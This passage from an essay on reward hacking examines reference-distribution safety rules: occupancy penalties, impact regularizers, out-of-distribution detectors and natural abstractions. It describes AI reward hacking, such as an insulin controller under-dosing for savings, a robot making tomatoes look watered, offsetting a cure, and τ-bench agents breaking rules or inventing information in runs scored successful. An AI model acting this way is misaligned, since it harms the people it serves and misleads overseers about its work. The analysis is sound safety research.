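The construction resembles the vase example. An agent in a good state can leave for a bad one and never return, and the proxy wrongly rates the bad state higher. The base policy leaves with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy with twice that probability. As γ approaches 1, both probabilities and the penalty for the difference between them shrink towards zero. But the new policy spends about two thirds of its time in the bad state, compared with about half for the base policy.

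This result concerns the average divergence per step. For the two cleaning robots, that average is about 0.014 nats, but the total over all steps, with the same discounting, is about 1.4 nats. A penalty on the total would not vanish as the horizon lengthened, which is another reason to set a KL budget for an agent's whole run instead of for each action.

### The insulin controller and four other tests

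Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five environments.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | mainly the cost of insulin | patient's health | imitates a standard feedback controller |
| Pandemic | omits the political cost of restrictions | includes it | imitates governments' strategies and some hand-written ones |
| Traffic | average speed | short commutes | imitates a model of human drivers |
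| Chatbot | a small model's ratings | a larger model's ratings | a model trained on example answers |
| Tomato garden | tomatoes that appear watered | tomatoes that are watered | a good policy with 10% random moves |

They could not calculate the occupancy measures directly in complex simulators, so they trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states apart. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures.

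The insulin pump example shows most clearly why states matter. The proxy rewards saving money, so the controller learns to make each insulin dose slightly smaller than the base policy would. The shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on doses stays small because each dose changes so little, while a penalty on states compares the glucose levels themselves.

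The scores below are true rewards, so higher (less negative) is better. Those for the insulin pump and traffic are in thousands.

| Training | Insulin pump | Pandemic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
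| Proxy, χ² penalty on states | −54.7 | −10.68 | −2.18 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

With the insulin pump, penalizing actions prevented the disaster, but even the best setting did slightly worse than the base policy. Penalizing states and actions together recovered most of the improvement possible with the true reward. In the pandemic, penalizing states alone worked better, possibly because it let the policy choose unusual restrictions as long as the epidemic followed a familiar course. In traffic, penalizing states alone did worse than penalizing actions alone, and penalizing both did best. The theorem covers the states-only version if the rewards don't depend on the action, but it doesn't predict which version will work better.

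These figures make all the penalties look better than they are, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. The strength matters a great deal. For the insulin pump, making the best state-action penalty five times as strong lowered the score to −113.3, well below the base policy's.

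Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the original method still visited some states that the base policy never had. The penalty for this is unlimited in theory, but the discriminator was trained too little to recognize those states. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the visits. Their own method trains a policy against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and its policies did better than the original method's when scored on such worst-case reward functions.

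A more basic difficulty arises when the best policy is itself far from the base policy. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank a near-ideal policy above both a safe policy and a reward-hacking one in each of four small grid worlds. In one world, the agent should collect diamonds, but flipping a switch makes worthless rocks give ten times as much reward. No strength worked there in any of 10 runs. In another, some strength worked in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the details. The test shows that a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack can also rule out the improvement. They didn't train new policies under the penalty, though, and doing so might have found a good compromise.

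### Chatbots and agents

For a chatbot that answers one question, comparing states and comparing actions are equivalent. The state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer, so the occupancy measure is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt. Training doesn't affect which prompts people send, so the prompt's probability cancels in any ratio of two policies' occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the equivalence also holds for KL divergence if each token counts as a separate action and the state is all the text so far, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state.

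They expected the two comparisons to differ once developers trained agents over many turns or with tools. Whether this happens depends on what counts as the state. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual penalty on actions with one on the occupancy of states and actions, for agents that shopped on a simulated website or did household tasks in a text game. Their state was the whole transcript, including the environment's replies. Both policies face the same environment, so the probabilities of its replies cancel. The penalty is then on actions again, as a weighted sum of their log-ratios with more weight on the early ones. The two comparisons differ only if many different transcripts can lead to the same state, as they can when the state is the contents of a database.

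Research from 2026 mostly uses state distributions to analyze the training of language-model agents. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also defines the state as the text so far, and emphasizes that training changes which contexts a model will later encounter. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves a limit on this effect. The two policies it compares start from the same tasks, so their state distributions are the same at the first turn. At each later turn, the difference grows by at most the average change in actions on the previous turn. A 1% change in actions at every turn could therefore produce a difference of up to 50% after 50 turns. *TeamTR* (2026) uses similar bounds when training teams of agents.

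Every step an agent takes can look normal on its own. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) scored a trained agent's actions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that they remained plausible under the base model. Some methods still use penalties on tokens for long tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) adds one to stop an agent from narrowing its behaviour as it repeatedly practises the same tasks, but mentions that some other recent methods have dropped the penalty.

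A penalty can also increase the variety of states an agent visits. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two agents trained from the same base model, one with a small extra penalty and one without. During training, the penalized agent reduced its repeated observations much faster and visited a substantially larger part of the state space.

### Familiar ends by unfamiliar means

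So far the danger has come from familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states. But an entirely new method may also lead to a familiar state, such as a cured patient or a repaired ecosystem. A state reference can permit such a method, which is an advantage over a rule that allows only what people already do.

How much a reference distribution of world states permits depends on whose states it contains. Suppose one in 1,000 patients with some disease recovers under the usual care, and a new treatment would cure half of them. If the state records only whether the patient recovers, √χ² is about 15.8, and with r at 0.9 the theorem's penalty is 6.9 standard deviations of the proxy. But recovery is so rare under the usual care that curing half the patients is an improvement of about 15.8 standard deviations. If the proxy rose by nearly as many of its own standard deviations, the gain would easily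 exceed the penalty. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could raise the recovery rate to at most 10%.

But if no patient has ever recovered, χ² is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. The designers could restore the guarantee's first condition by adding healthy people to the reference, since good health is common in the general population. However, they would then be assuming that the proxy is as reliable for cured patients as for people who were never ill.

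An agent can also reach a familiar end state through bad intermediate steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that rewarding an agent only for the final state leaves those steps unconstrained. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied τ-bench, where language models act as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up correct. They found broken rules, invented information or ignored requests in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, depending on the model and the task. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, so the exact figures deserve some caution. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring transcripts from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a later version of the benchmark.

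An occupancy measure is stricter than a check on the final state because it includes the states along the way. But it averages over time and over runs, so it loses some information about the route. For example, a controller that lets every patient's glucose run too high for a tenth of the time can have the same occupancy measure as one that leaves a tenth of patients too high all the time. A doctor would consider the second much worse. The designers could distinguish the two by adding to the state the time a patient has already spent at a dangerous level. Conservative planning, which tests the steps of a plan for familiarity, would catch some bad routes that a state reference misses, but would also reject many new treatments.

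### Choosing the variables

The KL and chi-squared divergences both depend on ratios, so changing units doesn't affect them as it does plain density. Leaving out a variable still can, because it merges states that differ only in that variable. Merging states can lower either divergence but never raise it, so an incomplete description can make a policy look more typical.

In the tomato garden, the robot can stand in a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered. Under the base policy, the robot rarely stands there, so a penalty on atypical states discourages it if the state includes the robot's position. If the state recorded only how wet the tomatoes looked, the penalty couldn't distinguish standing in the sprinkler from watering every tomato.

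The choice of variables also determines whether the means count as part of the end state. Suppose a system restores a polluted lake by releasing an engineered bacterium. The lake now resembles thousands of healthy ones in its clarity, oxygen and fish. If the bacterium also kills insects, the state reference misses this damage unless the description includes insects. Including the bacterium as well would make the lake unprecedented, even if the bacterium did no harm.

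*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes describing the world by billions of variables, so that an AI could hardly have a large effect without disturbing many of them. No past state would match such a description exactly, so counting how often each state has occurred would be useless. The proposal instead compares the expected world with the AI to the expected world without it. The reference is therefore a forecast. It is more sensitive to side effects, but it may also treat intended benefits as disturbances.

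The choice of forecast can create bad incentives. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes one called offsetting. An agent penalized for departing from a world where it never acted could cure a patient, collect its reward and then make the patient ill again, because the patient would have stayed ill in that world. A later review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), describes an alternative that compares each action with doing nothing from that point on. The cure then becomes part of the new starting point, so undoing it counts as a new effect. But this comparison does not penalize damage that doing nothing would also cause, such as the crash that follows when a driver lets go of the wheel.

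## Abstract features as the reference

In the tomato garden and the polluted lake, the verdict depended on which variables someone had chosen to record. A neural network can instead learn which features to compare. Two outcomes could then count as alike if they share what matters, even when their details differ. No two healthy lakes have the same oxygen reading at every depth, but "clear water and a stable fish population" describes thousands of them. A reference based on such features could ignore these differences and still rule out strange results, provided the network learns the right features and the score weights them sensibly.

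### From an input to a score

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and then uses the vector to choose a label. To score typicality, engineers ignore the label and measure how far the vector lies from those of familiar pictures. They often use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the familiar data's own spread as its unit. If e(x) is the feature vector of an input x, the squared distance to the nearest class is

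D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average vector of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A picture five units from the average on the first feature scores 25, while one five units away on the second scores only 0.25. Changing a feature's units has no effect, because Σ changes with them, but Le Lan and Dinh's nonlinear re-descriptions can still change the ranking.

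The score also depends on which familiar examples the engineers happened to collect. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, calculated how much a simple distance score would change with a different sample. The main part of the change is the spread of the nearest class in the direction of the new input, divided by the square root of the number of examples in that class. In one collection of skin-lesion pictures, the classes had between 80 and 4,693 reference examples. If the classes had equal spread, a verdict based on the smallest would be nearly eight times as unstable as one based on the largest.

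### When fine detail hides the subject

The same picture can count as typical or novel depending on the level of the features used to judge it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a likelier picture. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 color values, so the average log-density was about 3,300 bits higher for the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

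*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) traced this to low-level features that all natural images share. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so a model trained on any large set of photographs learns to assign high likelihood to smooth patches, and photographs of house numbers are smoother than photographs of animals. A crude score that only compared each pixel with the average of its surroundings correlated above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods.

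They also used a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, to separate a picture's subject from its texture. They combined the strengths of the waves from one picture with the positions of the waves from another. The mixed image looked mostly like the picture that supplied the positions, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the picture that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the other.

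Glow processes an image at three scales, and the last scale holds most of the information about the object. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore tried scoring images by the last scale alone. They also tried dividing the full likelihood by that of a background model trained on a very large and varied set of images. The figures below show how often an unfamiliar image ranked as less typical than a CIFAR-10 image, where chance is 50%.

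| Unfamiliar pictures | Full likelihood | Last scale only | Ratio to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.8% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| Scenes, such as rooms and buildings | 69.3% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with other kinds of animals and objects | 51.7% | 60.0% | 66.8% |

Using more abstract features nearly solved the house-number problem but helped little in the last row, where the unfamiliar pictures differ from the familiar ones in the kind of animal or object they show. An extra training step that penalized the model for rating general images as likely raised the score in that row to about 85%, but this step gave the model examples of what to reject.

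### Features that the training did not need

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of level. A feature score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but engineers use it to answer a different question, whether the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score ranked a dog as less typical than a picture from the classes it was trained on only 53.7% of the time. The network only had to distinguish cats from machines, so its training did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs.

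To find out how much of the error comes from missing information, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They treated its remaining error as the minimum for any score that uses those features. On one difficult set of pictures, this minimum was still above 5% for the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

Even when the features contain the information needed for detection, irrelevant differences can obscure it in a distance score. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse for others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what to look for.

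Adding an "anything else" category has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The question that Li and colleagues call wrong may be close to the right one for a safety rule. Designers who want to confine an optimizer care whether an outcome is unusual in a way that matters, and not much about which distribution it came from. The dog experiment is still a warning to them, because the network discarded a difference that matters to people but not to its training task. An optimizer could push a discarded property to an extreme without changing the feature vector.

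Better training doesn't reliably help a network detect unfamiliar pictures. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one image network, each trained differently. As the networks' accuracy on familiar pictures rose, their average detection of unfamiliar ones improved, then declined.

### Useful features, misleading distances

Other work supports the distinction between features containing information and detectors using it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) complements Li and colleagues' argument. In 19 tests, a classifier with labeled examples separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with scores of 87% to 100%, and no detector that had seen only familiar inputs matched it. In some tasks of *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, the detectors missed a signal that the features contained. In others, even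 a classifier with labeled examples found no signal.

Balachandran began with a detector that was supposed to flag office memos as unfamiliar. It did worse than chance, ranking them as less typical than other documents only 32.6% of the time. The memos were in the detector's own reference set, so they were typical relative to it. Removing them and retraining the model raised the figure to 91.1%.

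A distance score can also do worse than chance without any such mistake. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) described tweets by nine features of a small language model's internal activity, with ordinary tweets as the reference and hateful ones as the anomalies. A classifier trained on labeled examples ranked the two groups correctly 64.4% of the time, while distance from the reference, using the same features, did so only 44.4% of the time. The average position of the hateful tweets was further from the center, but the tweets were packed more tightly together.

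A group's mean squared distance from the reference point is the squared distance of its center from that point plus the group's spread. Suppose ordinary tweets are centered on the reference point with a spread of 3, while hateful ones are centered one unit away with a spread of 1. Their mean squared distances are 3 and 2, so the hateful tweets look more typical. Saghir found similar reversals for toxic comments and irony, but the distance score performed well above chance on spam and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Dangerous outcomes that closely resemble one another could therefore look more ordinary than the varied outcomes people are used to.

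### The ugly duckling theorem

If a score counts all features equally to avoid choosing among them, any two distinct objects come out equally similar. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s. The result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this standard, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

A pond has three birds: a white swan on the left, a white swan on the right, and a gray duckling on the left. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each bird, and here we can treat it as the set of birds it is true of. There are eight such sets, including the empty one, and three of them contain exactly two birds.

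| Birds in the set | A predicate true of just those birds |
|---|---|
| Both swans | white |
| Left swan and duckling | on the left |
| Right swan and duckling | white on the right, or gray on the left |

Each pair of birds shares exactly two predicates, the one in its row and the one true of all three birds. With n distinguishable objects, every pair shares 2^(n−2) of the 2^n possible predicates, so all pairs are equally similar by this count.

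The predicate in the last row is fair to include even though it combines two simpler ones, because a language could have a single word for it and would then need a combination to express "white". The swans are more alike than the other pairs only if some predicates count for more than others. If "white" has a weight of 10 and every other predicate has a weight of 1, the two swans score 11 and each of the other pairs scores 2.

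The theorem shows that the objects alone don't supply a weighting, not that all weightings are equally good. In a neural network, the weighting comes from the training task, the data and the choice of distance. This is why cats and dogs came out as similar in a network whose training had never required separating them.

### Ideals instead of averages

People could supply the weights by rating how typical things are, but by "typical" they don't always mean "close to the average". *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories* (Barsalou, 1985) showed this. For ordinary categories such as birds, people gave higher ratings to members that resembled the other members. For categories built around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, the ratings depended on closeness to an ideal and on how often people came across something as a member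 of the category, but resemblance to the other members did not explain them. The ideal diet food has no calories, so other things being equal, the most typical diet food is the one with the fewest.

A reference built from such ratings can reward extremes. Suppose the diet foods on record average 150 calories a serving, with a standard deviation of 50. A jelly made of water and indigestible fiber has no calories, so a distance score puts it three standard deviations below the average. A score trained on people's ratings might instead rank it among the most typical diet foods. An optimizer seeking the most typical diet food would then serve only the jelly, and its customers would starve, which is the kind of edge instantiation the score was meant to prevent.

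Many things people want from a powerful system, such as cures for a disease and ways to prevent a war, belong to goal-based categories. The designers could use the distance from the average instead, but this penalizes improvements as much as failures. Or they could stop at the best example on record, as the narrower rules in the number game stopped at 19, but then the system could only match the best existing diet food, never improve on it.

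### Natural abstractions

The main reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the world favors some features. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, says that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world. The hope is that training or evolution pushes very different learners to organize their thinking around that structure. If so, a system and its designers would use largely the same features, and neither set would be arbitrary.

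Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this must happen. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable has to account for all of the correlation between the two parts. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

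Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition means that once we know Λ, we learn nothing more about one part by examining the other. The second means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. If the parts are two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is an example of Λ. We can measure it in either region, and once we know it, the molecules in one region provide no further information about those in the other.

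If Alice's variable is natural, she can be sure that Bob's variable determines it, whichever one Bob uses, because Bob's variable must capture everything the two parts have in common, including the temperature. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as the hidden variable, since either one accounts for the correlation. Alice can therefore be sure only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable on their own, which is the second condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

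This gives a reason to weight temperature more heavily than an arbitrary set of molecular arrangements, and the ugly duckling theorem implies that such a reason is needed. But the guarantee applies only if Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. A system that has made a discovery no longer makes the same predictions as its designers, at least about the subject of the discovery. Natural latents also don't always exist.

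### Whether models converge

Wentworth and Lorell's evidence that concepts converge in practice includes the fact that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures, found each picture's ten nearest neighbors according to an image model and each caption's ten nearest according to a language model, and counted how many neighbors the two lists shared.

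Researchers have disputed this evidence throughout 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were.

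*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbor test with far more pictures. The overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may both have the only other car as their nearest neighbor. In a large one, the image model might match the picture to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches the caption to a car of the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

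In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in reply, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that the critics reach different conclusions because they apply tests of different strength. A point's ten nearest neighbors among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so overlap falls at least partly because the comparison is finer. Shi, Han and colleagues also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, so that kind of convergence remains an open question. The dispute is largely about the level of description at which the models need to agree.

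Agreement between models may also come from something other than the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more alike before training (a similarity score of 0.864) than after it (0.612), and attributes much of the similarity to their shared architecture. However, Gröger and colleagues found that network size inflates the score it used, so the raw figures are hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar models, since the similarity may only reflect shared statistics in the data. For example, photographs and captions both reflect what people thought was worth recording.

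The finding about distances may matter most for typicality, because a rule that rejects outcomes beyond a certain distance needs more than agreement about neighbors. Two models could agree that a new drug is closest to the penicillins and still disagree about whether it is close enough. Even if learners broadly agreed, one could still have features that the others lack, like the AlphaZero chess concepts that were missing from grandmasters' games.

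### When features come apart

Features that have always gone together can separate in a new situation. Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this model splintering, and calls the task of extending the old concept to the new situation concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he imagines an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of people. Every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it, and every picture of an unsmiling person has the word "sad". If the AI then gains the ability to change the words, it can produce an unsmiling face labeled "happy", and its training doesn't determine whether that counts as happiness.

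How typical this picture is depends on how the network stored the features. If it relied only on the word, the picture looks like any other happy one. If it stored the word and the expression separately, each is ordinary but the combination is new. Similarly, because patients who report no pain have usually recovered, a network might store pain and disease as a single feature. A drug that removed the pain but let the disease continue would then look like a cure.

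Listing every feature in advance would not solve this, because there are too many. Armstrong's example is a set of images that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but every curve in either digit also predicts the label. Images of a zero above a one would make the difference between top and bottom important, while images that join the left half of one digit to the right half of another would make other features important. Armstrong concludes that a system can learn from new, unlabeled data which features do not always occur together. Such data are another possible source of the weights that Watanabe's theorem requires, but they are available only once the unfamiliar cases appear.

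Armstrong proposes that a system that detects a split should generate several candidates for what the old concept could now mean. Sometimes only one successor is reasonable. A car in a new color is still a car, and physicists kept a modified concept of energy after relativity. Other concepts have several reasonable successors. One of Armstrong's examples is temperature, which is also Wentworth and Lorell's model of a natural latent. It could mean the physicist's quantity, defined by how energy changes with entropy, or how hot or cold something feels. Armstrong accepts that it is easy to construct cases where extrapolation fails, and thinks only experiments can show how often it will work.

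A cautious system could require an outcome to look typical under every candidate, much as Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability that any of its hypotheses assigns. The system would refuse to produce an unsmiling face labeled "happy", but also any useful result that separated two features for the first time, such as a painkiller as strong as morphine that was not addictive.

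## New scientific results at several levels of description

A painkiller as strong as morphine but not addictive would be new in one respect and ordinary in most others. If discoveries are usually like this, how much we lose by confining a system to typical outcomes depends on the respects in which its designers compare outcomes. Data on published research suggest that influential papers, at least, tend to combine mostly conventional material with a little that is unusual.

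### Conventional on average, unusual in part

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) analyzed 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. They described each paper by the pairs of journals in its reference list. For example, a paper that cites articles from the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* and from *Life Sciences* contains that pair. The 15,613 journals in their data can form about 122 million pairs.

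To find out how often each pair would occur by chance, they had a computer shuffle the citations. Every paper kept the number of citations it gave and received, and the spread of those citations over time, but the links were otherwise random. Each pair then received a score:

z = (real count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose a pair of journals occurs 40 times in a year, while the shuffled networks contain it 60 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is −4, so the pair is rarer than expected by chance. In 1980, *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*. A popular journal occurs in many pairs just because it is popular. Using the shuffled networks as a background distribution removes that effect, much as a background model removed the effect of GC content from the DNA scores.

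Uzzi and colleagues summarized each paper by the median score of its pairs, which measures how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th-percentile score, which measures how unusual its rarest pairs are. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67% had one below zero. But about 41% had a 10th-percentile score below zero, so many papers that were conventional overall included some pairs rarer than expected by chance.

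They then looked at which papers from 1990 to 2000 became hits, meaning that they were among the 5% most cited within eight years of publication.

| Median score | 10th-percentile score | Share that became hits |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of papers | Below zero | 9.11% |
| Upper half of papers | Above zero | 5.82% |
| Lower half of papers | Below zero | 5.33% |
| Lower half of papers | Above zero | 2.05% |

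Only 6.7% of papers were both highly conventional and partly unusual, but these became hits at nearly twice the base rate of 5%. The hit rate peaked among papers more conventional than 85% to 95% of the others.

Citations measure attention, not truth or value. A false claim can get many citations from papers that refute it, and a paper that draws on two fields may be cited more because it has two audiences. The figures also don't show that adding an unusual reference to a paper would improve it.

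Both numbers summarize the same journal pairs, so strictly speaking they belong to the same level of description. They show that a paper can be typical on average and atypical in part. Results do differ between levels when we compare journals with disciplines. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of journal pairs from different disciplines scored below zero, even though such pairs sound unusual.

An author can also make a new idea look familiar. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry rather than in the calculus he had used to develop them, and that Darwin began the *Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. A novelty score based on how these books present their ideas would understate how new the ideas were.

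### What reference lists miss

In 2014 Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans objected that differences between disciplines and between journals confound this measure. A field that spreads its work over many small journals could produce more rare pairs than a field with a few large ones, even if its ideas were no more original. A journal like *Nature* publishes work on almost any subject, so a pair that includes it is weak evidence of which ideas the paper combined. Uzzi and colleagues had found the same pattern within individual fields, which answers part of the objection, but the journals a paper cites are still only a rough indication of the ideas it uses.

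*New and atypical combinations* (2020) found that the usual measures of novelty measure essentially the same thing as measures of interdisciplinarity. A routine application of statistics to sociology might therefore score as more novel than a radical paper in pure mathematics that cites only mathematics.

Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared two scores of this kind with experts' opinions. The first is a revised version of Uzzi and colleagues' measure, which replaces the shuffled networks with a simple ratio. For journals i and j in a given year,

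commonness = N_ij N / (N_i N_j)

where N_ij is the number of times papers cite the two journals together, N is the number of all pairs, and N_i and N_j are the numbers of pairs that include each journal. If 10,000 of a million pairs include the first journal and 5,000 include the second, chance would produce about 50 pairs with both. If there are only five, the commonness is 0.1. A paper's novelty is the negative logarithm of the commonness at the 10th percentile of its pairs, so rarer pairs give a higher score.

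The second score, from *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. It gives a pair more weight if the two journals are rarely cited alongside the same other journals. Highly novel papers by this measure were more likely than others to be among the 1% most cited in the long run.

The experts' opinions came from F1000Prime, a service whose members recommended biomedical papers and tagged them with labels such as "new finding". Bornmann and colleagues used 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015. The table shows how much the expected number of each tag changed when a score rose by one standard deviation.

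| Experts' tag | Rare pairs | First-ever pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a new drug target | +59% | −4% |
| Introduces a new technique | +29% | 0% |
| Presents an interesting hypothesis | +18% | +2% |
| Presents a new finding | +7% | −4% |
| Confirms earlier work | −13% | −1% |
| Challenges established dogma | −10% | +2% |

The rare-pairs score was related to the experts' judgments in the direction hoped for, but it explained very little of the variation between papers. The first-ever-pairs score mostly did not match their judgments, although it had predicted long-run citations. Both scores use the same reference lists and differ only in what they count as unusual.

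In the last row, the most relevant here, papers that experts thought challenged established dogma tended to draw on more ordinary combinations of journals, as measured by the first score. This makes sense if overturning a field's belief usually requires arguing with that field's own literature, since a paper making an atypical claim would then cite typical sources.

A paper's references may also have little to do with where its ideas came from. In *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018), Tahamtan and Bornmann interviewed researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. They traced their ideas to practical problems, conversations with colleagues and contact with other disciplines, while the references mainly placed the ideas in context.

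### New combinations and new phrases

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared the novelty of combinations and of objects in about 1.1 million papers published from 2004 to 2024, of which about 700,000 used AI. They counted a paper's combinations as novel if its rare-pairs score was in the top tenth of its field. They counted its objects as novel if the title or abstract contained a phrase that no earlier paper had used and at least one later paper reused.

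They also divided the AI papers by how the researchers used AI. For each group, the table shows how many percentage points more likely its papers were to be novel in each sense than papers without AI, after adjusting for field, year and several other factors.

| Use of AI | New combinations | New phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Applying an existing model as a tool | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adapting a model to a problem in the field | +12.0 | +10.2 |
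| Developing AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 |

Papers that used AI as a tool had the largest advantage in new combinations and the smallest in new phrases. Before the adjustments, they were less likely than papers without AI to introduce a new phrase (17.9% versus 22.4%).

Ding and colleagues warn that tool papers' advantage in combinations may be partly, perhaps largely, mechanical, because a biologist who uses a computer-vision program to count cells has to cite both biology and computer science even if the study's conclusion is routine. When they excluded computer science papers, tool papers no longer led on a measure that combined unusual sources with citations.

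New phrases are also an imperfect measure of new objects, because people can rename old ideas. Requiring another paper to reuse the phrase screens out many useless coinages, but nobody can apply this test on the day a paper appears. A safety rule that requires judging outcomes in advance therefore could not use this measure.

The study covers only uses of AI that its papers mention, and most of those papers predate systems that can produce whole results by themselves. Those systems have since provided clearer cases, especially in mathematics.

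### New theorems from old rules

Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows by a small, fixed set of rules from definitions and results it has already accepted. One rule derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Every step of an accepted proof is therefore an instance of a known rule, whether the proof is a student's homework or the solution to a famous open problem.

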